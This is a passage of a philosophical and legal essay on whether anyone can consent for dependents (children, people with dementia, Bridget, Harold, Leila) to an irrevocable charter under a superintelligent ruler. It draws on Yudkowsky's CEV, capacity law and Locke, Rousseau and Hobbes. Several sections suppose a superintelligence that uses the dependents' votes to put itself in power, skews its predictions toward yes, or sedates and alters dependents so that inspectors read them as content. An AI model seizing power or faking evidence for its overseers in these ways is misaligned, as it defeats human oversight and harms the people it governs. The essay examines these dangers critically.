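Bridget leaves almost no record of her own words. Most of the messages about her come from her brother, so a language model trained on them would mostly learn how he describes her.

### Ninety who would accept and ten who would refuse

Even if a much better predictor had a reported accuracy of 90 per cent, up from 68, we could infer little from that figure alone about whether anyone had agreed to the charter.

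In a group of 100 dependents, 90 might accept the charter if they could understand it, and 10 might refuse. A proxy who knows nothing about any of them and says yes for all of them would be right about 90, but only because that many would have said yes anyway. He would be wrong about all 10 who would have refused.

Unlike him, two other proxies try to tell people apart. For simplicity, we can assume that each is as accurate with people who would accept as with people who would refuse.

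| Proxy | Correct answers out of 100 | Refusals found out of 10 | Acceptances mistaken for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 68 per cent right in each group | 68 | About 7 | About 29 |
| 90 per cent right in each group | 90 | 9 | 9 |

The proxies in the top and bottom rows have the same overall accuracy, but one identifies none of the ten people who would refuse and the other identifies nine. The proxy in the middle row is much less accurate overall than the one who always says yes, but identifies about seven of the ten. Anyone offering to predict dependents' votes should therefore report how many refusals the method identifies, as well as how often it is right.

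Even the best of these proxies would struggle to identify the people who would refuse. It correctly reports a refusal for nine of the 10 people who would refuse, but wrongly reports one for nine of the 90 who would not. Half of its 18 reported refusals are therefore mistaken, even though its error rate is only 10 per cent in each group, because refusals are rare.

The crude medical rule from 2007 has the same weakness. In one of the surveys behind it, 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts refusal for all of them is right for three-quarters of the group and wrong for everyone who would want to be kept alive. Following the majority may still be the best policy for a doctor with no other evidence, and good new evidence about one patient can change that patient's treatment. But the charter would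 bind the ten along with the ninety, so identifying the ten would help only if the drafters were willing to exempt them or to count their refusals against the charter.

Under simple majority rule, these errors don't change the result, because the charter would still win among these dependents by 90 to 10 rather than 100 to 0. They matter if the charter needs the support of 95 per cent, or if each person's agreement is supposed to be what gives the ruler authority over that person. If the invented proportions held for the world's 2.3 billion children, the proxy who always says yes would be wrong about 230 million of them.

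Even a perfect prediction that someone would agree does not mean that they have agreed. Suppose an estate agent correctly guesses that a woman would accept £300,000 for her house. The guess is a good reason to make her an offer, but she has not yet sold the house. If she is in a coma, the guess may be a good reason for her attorney to sell. But however accurate it is, he can sell only because she or a court gave him the power to do so.

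### What Yudkowsky would extrapolate

A preference predictor estimates the answer a person would actually give. The proposal in Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is based instead on what people would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred decides to take box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

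On much harder questions, a superintelligence would use detailed knowledge of people's minds to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that most of them would share. A strong, settled preference could count for more than a weak and confused one, so this would not be a simple majority vote.

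Yudkowsky recognized that these extrapolations could go wrong and suggested three measures of the danger. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. When spread is high, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should also be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and listen carefully for "no", so that a prediction that would be hard to explain to the person could be grounds for stopping something but not for starting it. Later in the same essay, he became less sure that such rules belonged in the system's first design, because they might make it too hard to improve.

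Leila's spread on the charter is very high. At eighteen she might be a devout supporter of the ruler or a committed opponent, and much of what will shape her view hasn't happened yet. Under Yudkowsky's original rule, the system should leave the question open for her, which an irrevocable charter would prevent.

The wider aims of CEV don't support the charter either. Yudkowsky wanted humanity to remain in charge of its own future and expected people to vote directly once they had grown wise enough. If extrapolation showed that people would reject being ruled by their extrapolated wishes, he thought the system should replace itself or shut down. The charter has no such procedure.

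Yudkowsky set a stricter limit for dealings between humans. A helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans are bad at it and too fond of interfering with others "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's decision. Yudkowsky noted that society makes exceptions, such as for parents and children, but he called them dangerous. Harold's daughter would be well past this limit if she claimed that a wiser Harold would have voted yes. Yudkowsky did not hold a superintelligence to the same limit, because an all-powerful servant that merely obeyed could let someone destroy himself with a foolish wish.

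### Infants, brain damage and Alzheimer's disease

Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence should not simply follow each individual's own extrapolated volition, because the result might be alarming in the case of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. Their minds, extrapolated alone, might lack the "moral and social complexity" to want what most people would call rescue.

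The problem is clearest with an infant. Parents expect a baby to become an adult, and her genes guide her development that way, but at six months she has no such plan in her mind. If a machine gave her more knowledge and faster thought, then followed whatever she wanted at each step, she might never become anything like a human adult. Yudkowsky feared she would instead become a "super-infant", with vastly greater powers and no interest in growing up.

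If a dependent is to grow into an adult, the standard for that growth must come from outside her. Yudkowsky suggested that humanity might define a range of acceptable minds and require any other mind to grow into one of them, much as a six-year-old has to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. He didn't insist on this, and wrote that people in the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with super-infants and ask who we were to judge.

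He preferred to leave the question to the extrapolated wishes of humanity, mainly because that choice is easier to undo. A collective process can later hand power to individuals. But if every individual has the final say from the start, no collective process remains to correct the rules for how they affect one another, so the designers would have to get those rules right the first time. He admitted that the majority might make a terrible mistake. One safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome before launch and may only approve or stop it. He imagined this judge facing grieving parents on one side and scholarly moral arguments for their loss on the other.

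Yudkowsky seems right that an infant's present wishes cannot be the standard for how it should grow. But this weakens any claim that the resulting adult speaks for the infant. Leila is old enough to have wishes, but if a machine only imagines her with more facts and quicker thoughts, it gets the answer of a very intelligent six-year-old. To get an adult's answer, it must also imagine an upbringing for her. The same child may vote differently if she grows up among farmers in a strict religious community than if she grows up among scientists in a large city, so whoever chooses the upbringing helps determine the vote.

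Yudkowsky joked that he could describe a process as extrapolating Fred's volition even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving leaves. A machine could make a similar mistake with Bridget. If it imagines her with fluent speech, adult reasoning and an interest in constitutions, then asks this woman about the charter, the answer will come from someone very different from Bridget. A proxy would learn more about what to protect from Bridget's liking for certain music and her attachment to her brother.

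Yudkowsky's proposal lets the machine examine a mind's history as well as its present state, so it could predict Harold's choice from either the man who signed the statement nine years ago or the contented man in the care home. More intelligence would not settle which of them should speak for Harold, because that depends on what his past self is entitled to demand of his present self.

### Being counted without being asked

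Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, includes every living human in the process. It asks directly why this should cover very young children, who cannot vote for or against anything, and gives four reasons:

- Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems a much nastier thing to do than ignoring the powerless dead.
- The children will actually live in the future that the system shapes.
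- Their relatives might take offence if the system left them out.
- "Everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people with different interests could settle on.

The last two are reasons for adults to keep the peace with one another. They would give no protection to an orphan whom nobody would miss, or to children in a world where most adults happily agreed to leave them out. The children's place in the future is a better reason, because it would hold even if no relative complained. It is especially strong for Leila, who may live under the ruler for eighty years. It is weaker for Harold, unless the ruler can extend his life, so his inclusion depends more on the first reason.

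Elsewhere, the same text gives a reason for leaving out the dead that is hard to reconcile with including infants. On this argument, the dead can safely wait because they are not here to protest and living people can always decide to include them later. Infants cannot protest about the design of an AI either, and adults could also include them later. But if only adults counted at the start, Leila's wishes would affect the outcome only as much as adults cared about them. Most parents would care a great deal about their own children, but Bridget, who has one attentive brother, would have less security, and people in institutions whose families have stopped visiting would have less still.

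A commenter on the page disputes equal weights, arguing that if the aim is to stop people from fighting over the system, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence to remove any reason to fight. Young children and people with profound disabilities can't fight, so under this plan they might get no influence of their own. The commenter may be right about how to keep the peace, but dependents have no bargaining power, so they need a moral claim to be counted.

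Arbital also describes a safeguard that would favour people with power. Before acting on everyone's extrapolated wishes, the system would check whether the project's contributors, as extrapolated, would accept the result, weighting each by contribution. Leila, Harold and Bridget would have no part in this check. If the extrapolated contributors rejected the result, the system would try again without any extrapolated mind that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it held unchecked power. An infant's mind, extrapolated without a standard of growth, might well be one of these, so the fallback could exclude her for lacking a concern she was never given the chance to develop.

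Suppose the designers avoid all this and count every dependent fully and fairly, which would be worthwhile. A school that plans its buildings around a census of the district's children serves them better than one that ignores them. But a newborn counted in that census hasn't consented to it or to the building plan. Consent requires her to do something that gives permission, and to be able to withhold it, whereas CEV requires only that the machine have a good enough model of what she would want.

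Her preferences could also be counted and still be outvoted. Arbital cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each viewpoint has limited influence and may use much of it on the issue that matters most to it. This model could help the ten refusers from the earlier example if they objected strongly and the other ninety barely cared. If the ninety cared just as much, the ten would still lose, and the outcome would bind them without their agreement even though their objections had been counted.

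Neither children nor capable adults consent to something merely because a machine has extrapolated their wishes. Capable adults can say today whether they want such a machine to run, but young children cannot, so including them in the machine's calculations would not settle who may agree to the arrangement on their behalf.

### The superintelligence as proxy

If the superintelligence itself answered for dependents, it could put itself in power by saying yes. Someone will eventually suggest this anyway, because the superintelligence could know Harold's letters better than his daughter does, spend years of thought on Bridget's likes and dislikes, and avoid the stress that impairs a relative's judgment.

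The rule against self-dealing limits what an attorney may give himself from the estate he manages, so a court does not have to determine what he was thinking. This protection matters more when the proxy is harder to understand, so a superintelligence would have a weaker claim to an exception than a human attorney.

A machine can have a stake in the decision even if it has no money, no family and perhaps no feelings. If its designers built it to cure disease and prevent war, it could do both far more easily with the whole planet under its authority. Its good intentions might therefore bias it towards concluding that a dependent would consent to that authority, just as good intentions often bias human reformers.

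The people who built the machine may have more familiar interests. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, imagines Brad, an ageing novelist who has lived for decades with a superintelligent companion called Amer. His hands have begun to tremble, he forgets words, and he has adopted his orphaned nephew Christopher, whom Amer has helped to raise. Brad longs to name Amer as the decision-maker on every legal form. No human knows him as well, but the company that made Amer can alter her personality, control what she may say or shut her down. Cheong argues that the company is therefore a third party to the relationship, and that Amer cannot act as a check on it.

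Cheong leaves room for machines to make some decisions for people. Powers of attorney and advance directives could meet some of Brad's needs, and legislators could let machines perform particular functions under strict conditions. That seems reasonable when Amer is choosing between two treatments for Brad and the company gains little from either. Cheong is more cautious about legally protecting Amer's role in raising Christopher after Brad's death. The charter goes much further than either case, because the machine would be deciding on its own power over everyone, including people who never chose it as a companion.

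Relatives have a milder version of this fear about the predictors now under discussion. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, and the other five said they would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. But a common worry was that somebody might use predictors to deny patients expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minorities. A hospital that saves money when its software predicts a refusal has a financial reason not to check those predictions closely for errors.

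Errors in favour of the charter would be even harder to catch. Suppose the superintelligence passes every test on capable adults, who can confirm or correct its predictions. It then reports that 97 of the 100 imaginary dependents would accept the charter, when the true number is 90. The tests on adults cannot expose the mistake, because the dependents differ from those adults in their capacity to choose for themselves. Nobody can ask the seven refusers it missed either. Even without lying, the system could make this error through a slight bias towards yes in a thousand small judgments about what infants would come to value.

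A second set of predictions from another AI system would help if different people had built that system from different data and it would gain nothing from either result. A rival that hoped to rule instead would have a reason to report that dependents would refuse. Human proxies would not be neutral either, since they would live under the charter, but voting yes would not make them the ruler. Other people can also follow a parent's reasoning well enough to challenge it, but they might not be able to do the same with a superintelligence's.

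The candidate could share what it knows about a dependent without casting the dependent's vote. Harold's daughter might ask it to find letters in which he discussed AI, then read them herself, just as a court may hear a witness who has an interest in the case. She would have good reason to believe the candidate if it reported that Harold would vote no, because that would go against its own interest. She should give less weight to a report that he would vote yes, because he signed a refusal and can no longer object, and the report would come from the only party that would rule him as a result.

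## Does the dependent's own acceptance or refusal count?

Leila might say that she likes the idea of a clever computer in charge, or that it frightens her. Bridget might push away the tablet on which the candidate ruler speaks to her. Neither reaction would be legal consent, but the law often gives weight to what people without capacity accept or refuse, and sometimes treats their refusal as decisive. How much weight their reaction gets depends largely on what other people want to do to them and why.

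### Assent in medical research

Assent is a dependent's own agreement, which carries weight but is not full legal consent. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), researchers with federal health funding usually need permission from a child's parents and assent from the child. Assent means "affirmative agreement", so a child who merely fails to object has not given it. An ethics committee decides whether the children in a study can assent, considering their ages, maturity and psychological state.

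If a capable child says no to a study that offers her no benefit, the researchers normally cannot enrol her, even if her parents want them to. An ethics committee can waive the need for a child's assent mainly when she is too young to be reasonably consulted, or when the study may offer a benefit that is important to her health and available nowhere else. A ten-year-old can therefore refuse to give extra blood for science, but her refusal might not keep her out of a trial of the only drug that might cure her leukaemia.

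Supporters of the charter would probably rely on the exception for benefits, since a superintelligence might cure diseases that human doctors cannot. But the exception applies only when the benefit is unavailable outside the research. The drafters would have to show that a superintelligence could cure Leila only if it also ruled her, but a hospital under a human government could presumably use the superintelligence's discoveries. Unlike a drug trial, the superintelligence's rule would also last for the rest of her life.

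For some riskier studies that offer no direct benefit, the rules give each ward of the state an advocate with no ties to the researchers or the guardian organization. Giving wards similar advocates in a charter vote would partly answer Justice Brennan's worry about those whose only proxy is the state.

### Mature minors

English law lets some children under 16 consent to medical treatment themselves. The rule comes from a 1985 case in which the House of Lords rejected a challenge by Victoria Gillick, a mother, to official guidance on contraception for girls under 16. Lady Hale, in the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of D (A Child)* (2019), recounts the majority's reasoning that parents have power over a child for the child's sake and lose it as the child becomes able to decide. For medical treatment, Lord Scarman set the threshold at "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to "understand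 fully what is proposed". Lord Denning had earlier called parental custody "a dwindling right" that "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice".

Like an adult's capacity, a child's competence is specific to the decision. If Lord Scarman's requirement that a child understand "fully" is read literally, no teenager could meet it for rule by a superintelligence, whereas an adult need only understand the main points. A sensible fifteen-year-old who understands the charter as well as her parents do could fairly object to being held to a stricter test.

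English courts give a competent child's refusal less force than her consent. In Re W (1992), the Court of Appeal let doctors treat a 16-year-old girl for anorexia against her wishes. Lord Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket that protects a doctor from being sued. The doctor needs only one, and can get it from the patient or from someone with parental responsibility. A court can also authorize the treatment. This makes it easy to override a child's refusal, and critics have asked how she can be mature enough to accept treatment but not to refuse it.

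When a child refuses life-saving treatment, judges mostly put the child's survival to adulthood first. In Re E (1990), a judge authorized blood transfusions for a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia, although the boy and his parents objected on religious grounds. The ruling kept him alive until he turned eighteen and could decide for himself. He then refused further transfusions and died.

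With the charter, the same concern for the adult the child will become favours respecting the child's refusal. If a fifteen-year-old opposes the charter, overruling her would take away her chance to decide at eighteen. To overrule her, a court would need evidence that she would be in grave danger without the charter. One adult's consent should not be enough to protect the drafters legally, because they would then need only one willing adult for each child.

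### Supported decisions

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. States must give disabled people the support they need to exercise this capacity, and safeguards must respect their "rights, will and preferences".

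In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the Convention held that a person's poor decision-making skills never justify removing her legal capacity, even for one decision, and that states must replace substituted decisions with supported ones. A supporter might explain a tenancy with pictures, allow several days for questions and then help the tenant tell the landlord what she has decided. The supporter doesn't decide for her, and she can dismiss him at any time. On this view, much of the guardianship law in most countries must be abolished, including the best-interests standard of the Mental Capacity Act.

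General comments carry authority but do not bind governments, and several governments disagree with this one. When it ratified the Convention, Australia declared that it understood the text to allow substituted decisions as a last resort, with safeguards. Article 12 does not expressly forbid substituted decisions.

One objection is that some people cannot form or express any will on a complex matter. Bridget could choose between two bedrooms after sleeping in each, but she could not form an opinion about a constitution, however many pictures she was shown. Someone would have to decide for her, and calling that person a supporter would only make their power harder to see.

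The committee replies that, when serious efforts to learn a person's will have failed, her proxy must act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. For many decisions this is an improvement, because it keeps the proxy from substituting their own idea of a good life for hers. If Bridget cries in noisy rooms and relaxes near water, her brother has good reason to choose a quiet home by the river, even if he thinks a city would do her more good.

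But he would have nothing comparable to interpret on the charter, so if he says yes, the political judgment is his own. The reply therefore gives a proxy better evidence, but the decision is still the proxy's rather than the dependent's.

Article 12 also calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and for regular review by an independent body. A superintelligence that offered to be Bridget's supporter while seeking to rule her would struggle to meet these conditions.

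### Contentment as consent to confinement

In June 2026, British judges gave the reactions of people without capacity much more legal force, and disability charities were appalled.

The dispute concerned Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids states to deprive people of their liberty without a lawful procedure and lets detained people challenge their detention in court. A deprivation of liberty requires confinement, the absence of valid consent, and state responsibility. In the Cheshire West case (2014), the Supreme Court had adopted an "acid test" for people who lacked capacity to decide where to live. They were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, however happy they seemed. Lady Hale wrote that comfortable living arrangements made no difference.

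Two of the people in that case were sisters, known as MIG and MEG. As Thomas and Lee (2026) recount, MIG lived with a foster mother whom she called "Mummy", and had never tried to leave. MEG lived in a small health-service home, where she took tranquillizers and staff sometimes restrained her. The court held by four votes to three that both were deprived of their liberty, which entitled them to formal safeguards.

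Northern Ireland's health minister later proposed a code of practice that would let people without capacity consent to their confinement by showing their wishes and feelings. Seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously allowed this in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) and overruled *Cheshire West*. They replaced the acid test with an assessment of the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions. They also held that a person who lacks legal capacity can give valid consent if she is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living arrangements and can show whether she is happy with them. Nobody may infer consent if there is serious doubt about her attitude.

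Lord Sales and Lady Simler, who wrote the judgment, based this partly on respect for dignity. They thought that whether a place feels like a home or a prison is so basic that someone with limited understanding can still have a meaningful opinion about it. The charities had argued that apparent contentment should never count as consent, because some people's feelings are very hard to read. The judges found this too crude and warned that it would expose people to needless and intrusive assessments. They concluded that neither MIG nor MEG had been deprived of her liberty.

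In *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) highlight the court's comments on people who cannot express any view. The court agreed with an earlier ruling that SM, a 12-year-old girl with profound disabilities, was not deprived of her liberty, because she could neither leave her placement nor form a wish to leave, and so nobody was stopping her from doing anything. The judges also suggested that, where someone cannot express a view, it may be appropriate to look to the view of whoever has authority to decide in their best interests. No party had asked for this, and it may let a proxy's approval take a dependent outside the protection of Article 5.

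### Why this is not a waiver

The judges' reasoning rules out the argument that Bridget could accept the charter by smiling at it. Paragraph 52 of the judgment, reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), distinguishes valid consent to confinement from consent to waive a Convention right. A waiver has to be free and fully informed, and the person needs legal capacity to make it. Valid consent to confinement belongs to the earlier question of whether there is any deprivation of liberty at all.

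A woman who spends the weekend at a friend's house because she is enjoying herself has not waived her right against false imprisonment, and nobody has infringed it. If she asks to go home and her friend bolts the door, the right protects her in full. Similarly, if MIG began trying to leave and her carers kept stopping her, her earlier contentment would not rule out the safeguards, and she would probably be entitled to them again.

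Harold's contentment may therefore show that his care home is not detaining him, but it cannot bind him to stay if he becomes unhappy next year. The charter would bind him even then. He would also fail the awareness condition, because he knows his room and his carers but cannot understand what the charter is.

### The critics

Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, the three charities that intervened in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Mind warned that the ruling removes basic protections from potentially hundreds of thousands of severely disabled people. The charities' barrister, Oliver Lewis, told the International Bar Association that carers might misread people who communicate without speech. He also feared that officials would count people as consenting who were under pressure, or who depended on a carer and were afraid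 to say what they wanted.

Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, objects that a person who lacks capacity to decide about her care cannot give valid consent to it, so the court is using the word "consent" without what gave it meaning. He cites a 1971 European case about three destitute men who had asked the police to detain them. The judges held that the men could still claim the protection of Article 5, even though they had capacity and had given themselves up. Wells thinks it perverse that disabled people should lose the same protection merely because they seem content.

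The court would answer that its idea of consent never depended on capacity. But that does not address another argument Wells makes. The safeguards gave people who could not go to court an outsider who asked why they were confined. Now the people who arrange someone's care may first judge that she is content, and if they do, there may be no outsider to check whether they were right. An error is most likely to go unnoticed when she is too frightened, sedated or isolated to object.

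Government guidance of 15 June tries to reduce this risk. According to Thomas and Lee, it tells practitioners not to equate compliance with consent, and to look for sedation, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and a wish not to be a burden. If in doubt, they should still use the formal safeguards or go to court.

Early cases show how much depends on who reports that the person is content. Loomes-Quinn (2026) describes a July hearing about a man in his 60s with a moderate learning disability, whose sister said that he was happy and settled. Everyone agreed that he was no longer deprived of his liberty, and that may well be right, since nobody locked him in, restrained him or sedated him. AR, a man of 25 with a learning disability and autism, lived under much heavier restrictions, including locked doors, window restrictors and 24-hour one-to-one support. A summary of *Re AR (Whether restrictions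 amount to a deprivation of liberty)* reports that the judge applied the new ruling but was scathing about it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy reports that the case is on its way to the Court of Appeal.

The Supreme Court seems right that MIG's happiness with her foster mother should matter to the law, but Wells also seems right that it should not decide whether anyone independent visits her. The law could let her contentment influence where she lives while someone from outside keeps checking on her. The judges did not think that a need for such checks justified a wider definition of deprivation of liberty, so Parliament would have to provide them in some other way.

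### Parents and teenagers after the judgment

In Re D (2019), the Supreme Court limited what parents can accept for an older child. D had autism and a mild learning disability, and at 16 he lived in a placement with locked external doors, which he could leave only for planned activities. His parents agreed to the arrangement, and nobody doubted that it was good for him. But the majority held that parents cannot consent to what would otherwise be a deprivation of liberty for a child of 16 or 17, even one who lacks capacity. Lady Hale thought the safeguards existed for cases where parents might not always act in their child's best interests, though she did not question the motives of D's parents.

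The 2026 judgment did not overrule Re D, and Kelly and colleagues note that the judges did not discuss it. D's parents would still be unable to consent to a deprivation of his liberty, but fewer placements now count as a deprivation of liberty, and the young person's own acceptance can count as valid consent. When D was 15 and living in a hospital unit, a judge said that his enjoyment of the place made no difference, whereas a 16-year-old's enjoyment might now be decisive.

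The law is less clear for younger children. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Capacity Report*, discuss Mustafa, a 15-year-old whose court-appointed guardian argued that he was complying rather than consenting, and might change his mind whenever staff restrained him. The judge found no deprivation of liberty because Mustafa was generally happy and the school either had his consent or could restrain him under its ordinary powers. Ruck Keene and colleagues doubt that the school's powers support this finding, because a power to restrain a child does not show whether his situation requires legal authority.

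Under what remains of Re D, a father cannot authorize the state to confine his 16-year-old daughter in a locked placement for a year, even for her own good. This is awkward for the charter's supporters, because it would be strange if he could still authorize a ruler she could never escape.

### Harold then and now

Harold's signed statement conflicts with his present contentment, and philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1990s. Much of the debate concerns Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in a journal article. She opened mystery novels at random pages, painted much the same picture every day, and seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known.

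In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He asked whether her doctors should treat her if she then caught pneumonia. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a good meal, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole goes well by one's own standards. A woman who has prized her independence may have a critical interest in not ending her life in complete dependence, and Dworkin thought this interest survives after she forgets it. He saw autonomy as the right to shape one's life according to one's own character. Since Margo can no longer do that, he thought her last competent decision should govern.

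Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that few people plan their lives as carefully as Dworkin supposed, and that people who sign such documents usually know little about what life with dementia is like. Competent patients can change their minds as they learn more, but Margo cannot revise the document. Dresser would give priority to Margo as she is now, a woman who enjoys her days and would die if her doctors withheld a simple treatment.

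Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that both had underestimated people with dementia. Many of them, at least in the early and middle stages, can still value things as well as want them. Someone who wants a biscuit does not mind losing the desire, but a man who insists every morning on helping frailer residents to breakfast may think he would be a worse person if he stopped caring about them. Jaworska held that such values deserve respect as the person's own, even if the person needs others to work out how to act on them.

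For Harold, Dworkin's view clearly supports a no vote. His wishes about how to live included how he would be governed, and he put his decision in writing while he had capacity. On Jaworska's view, his daughter should first find out whether he still values anything relevant to the vote. If he grew angry whenever a machine gave him orders, or proudly told visitors that he trusted the new system, she would have something to weigh against his written statement or alongside it. But his dementia is advanced, and he shows neither attitude.

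Dresser's position seems to favour a yes vote, but it is weaker here than in Margo's case. Margo enjoys the life that her document would end. Harold enjoys his lunch, his carers and his armchair, and a no vote would leave him these. He would lose only the possible benefits of a superintelligent ruler, such as a treatment for his dementia, and he might get that without the charter. His calm when carers mention the charter is not a change of mind, because he doesn't understand what they are talking about. His daughter should follow the statement unless refusing would deprive him of something important that he could not get in any other way.

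### When the ruler can produce contentment

After the vote, a supporter might cite millions of contented dependents as evidence that the charter was right for them. Their happiness would matter for its own sake. If Bridget has more music, gentler carers and less pain, her life has improved, whoever arranged it. But she might also seem content because the ruler had put a sedative in her food, kept her from anything she might miss, or altered her brain so that she no longer minded neglect.

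Carers can already do some of this, which is why the Supreme Court treated sedation as a reason to give compliance less weight. A superintelligence could probably do it more subtly and on a far larger scale. Suppose an inspector initially thinks the ruler is equally likely to treat Bridget well or badly. Suppose also that Bridget would seem content 95 per cent of the time if treated well, and 30 per cent of the time if treated badly. If the inspector finds her content, the probability that she is well treated rises from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76 per cent. But if the ruler can make her seem content 95 per cent of the time even when it treats her badly, her apparent contentment is no evidence of good treatment, and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

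A ruler could alter its dependents' moods without being malicious. If its designers told it to keep dependents satisfied and measured its success by their moods, altering those moods might be easier than improving their care.

Inspectors could look for other evidence, such as medical records, staffing levels and how Bridget behaved after a week somewhere the ruler did not control. Under the charter, however, the ruler could control the records and would govern the inspectors, and there would be no place outside its control. People could reasonably have serious doubt about any contentment that nobody could check independently, and under the Supreme Court's rule, serious doubt prevents an inference of consent. If Bridget began eating a soup she had pushed away for thirty years, her brother could not tell whether the ruler had improved the soup or changed her.

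## Can anyone give political consent for another person?

Leila's fears and Harold's calm do not amount to accepting or rejecting the charter, so its supporters need someone else to consent for them. Choosing a permanent ruler for another person is a different kind of act from consenting to their surgery, and philosophers were arguing more than three centuries ago about whether a parent could do it for a child.

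### A father's promise

In his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) argued that a man must keep his own promises but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". He reasoned that a grown son is as free as his father was, so the father can no more give away his son's liberty than a stranger's. Locke was answering royalists such as Sir Robert Filmer, who traced the power of kings to Adam's power over his children. Some royalists argued that people are born subjects because their forefathers submitted to a government and bound their descendants too.

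Locke thought that parents have power over young children because they have a duty to care for a child who cannot yet reason. He compared this power to swaddling clothes that loosen with age and eventually drop off. Until then, whoever understands for the child "must will for him too". The power passes from a father who abandons his child to the foster-father who takes over the child's care. A parent can also entrust a child's upbringing to someone else, for example by apprenticing a son to a tradesman. But Locke denied that a mother could make rules "of perpetual obligation" to limit her children's liberty for life. On this view, Leila's father could let a superintelligence teach and look after her while she is young, but he could not extend its authority past her childhood.

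Sons usually did end up under their fathers' governments, which Locke explained by the inheritance of land. States do not let anyone remove territory from their control, so an heir can keep the family estate only if he accepts the government over it. Each heir makes this choice separately as he comes of age, so nobody notices it, and people conclude that they were born subjects. Someone who owns nothing consents tacitly by lodging in the country or even travelling on its roads, but his obligation lasts only while he stays. He can leave and join another commonwealth or help to found one on empty land.

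Tacit consent was always the weakest part of the theory. David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor peasant who cannot afford to emigrate does not consent to his government by staying, just as a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Under the charter, everyone would be as unable to leave as the peasant, so Leila could not consent to it at eighteen just by staying.

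Locke was stricter with adults who consent expressly. He held that they remain subjects for good unless the government is dissolved or formally expels them. Leila's father might therefore bind himself permanently by voting yes, though Locke denied elsewhere that anyone can give another person absolute, arbitrary power over his own life. Her father could not bind Leila, even on moderate terms.

This argument is harder to apply to Bridget, because it relies on the child growing up. Locke held that people who never gain reason are "never set free from the government of their parents". Bridget will never be as free as her brother, so a supporter might say that he can commit her for life. But Locke described this lasting power as part of the duty to look after one's offspring, and he made parental power depend on actual care. If the ruler neglected Bridget, the reasoning about the foster-father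 would give authority over her to someone who would care for her, but the charter would prevent that transfer. Even if her brother has authority over her for the rest of her life, it does not follow that he may give it to a guardian whom nobody can replace.

### Rousseau and Hobbes

Rousseau reached a similar conclusion in *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He argued that even if a man could give himself to a master, he could not give his children, because their liberty belongs to them. Before they are old enough to judge, a father can set conditions in their name for their "preservation and well-being", but he cannot give them away "irrevocably and without conditions". Rousseau concluded that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, and that it would then no longer be arbitrary.

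Rousseau objected to a gift that was both irrevocable and unconditional. A drafter could try to meet his objection by adding conditions to the charter, such as a guarantee of food, schooling and medical care for every child. But a father who sets conditions for his daughter's welfare needs someone to enforce them. The conditions protect her little more than an unconditional gift would if the ruler alone decides whether it has met them and nobody can remove it.

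Rousseau also thought that peace and comfort could not make such a gift acceptable. He wrote that a despot's subjects may enjoy civil tranquillity, but that people live tranquilly in dungeons too.

The charter's supporters would find Hobbes more useful. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, chapter 20 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a parent's right to rule a child comes from the child's consent, "either express, or by other sufficient arguments declared", and not from begetting the child. Where there are no marriage laws, the mother has authority first, because she can feed the infant or abandon it. If she abandons it and someone else feeds it, authority passes to the rescuer. Hobbes reasoned that people submit to others to stay alive, so everyone "is supposed to promise obedience" to whoever has the power to save or destroy him. The rescuer's authority also extends to the child's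 children and grandchildren.

On this theory, a superintelligence might not need a vote from Leila's father. If it controlled the food and medicine that kept her alive, it could claim that she had already promised to obey. But a newborn makes no promises, and Hobbes wrote later in *Leviathan* that children have no power to make a covenant. He left some room for them to approve a guardian's acts once they can reason, but that is a different basis for authority from a promise implied by being kept alive.

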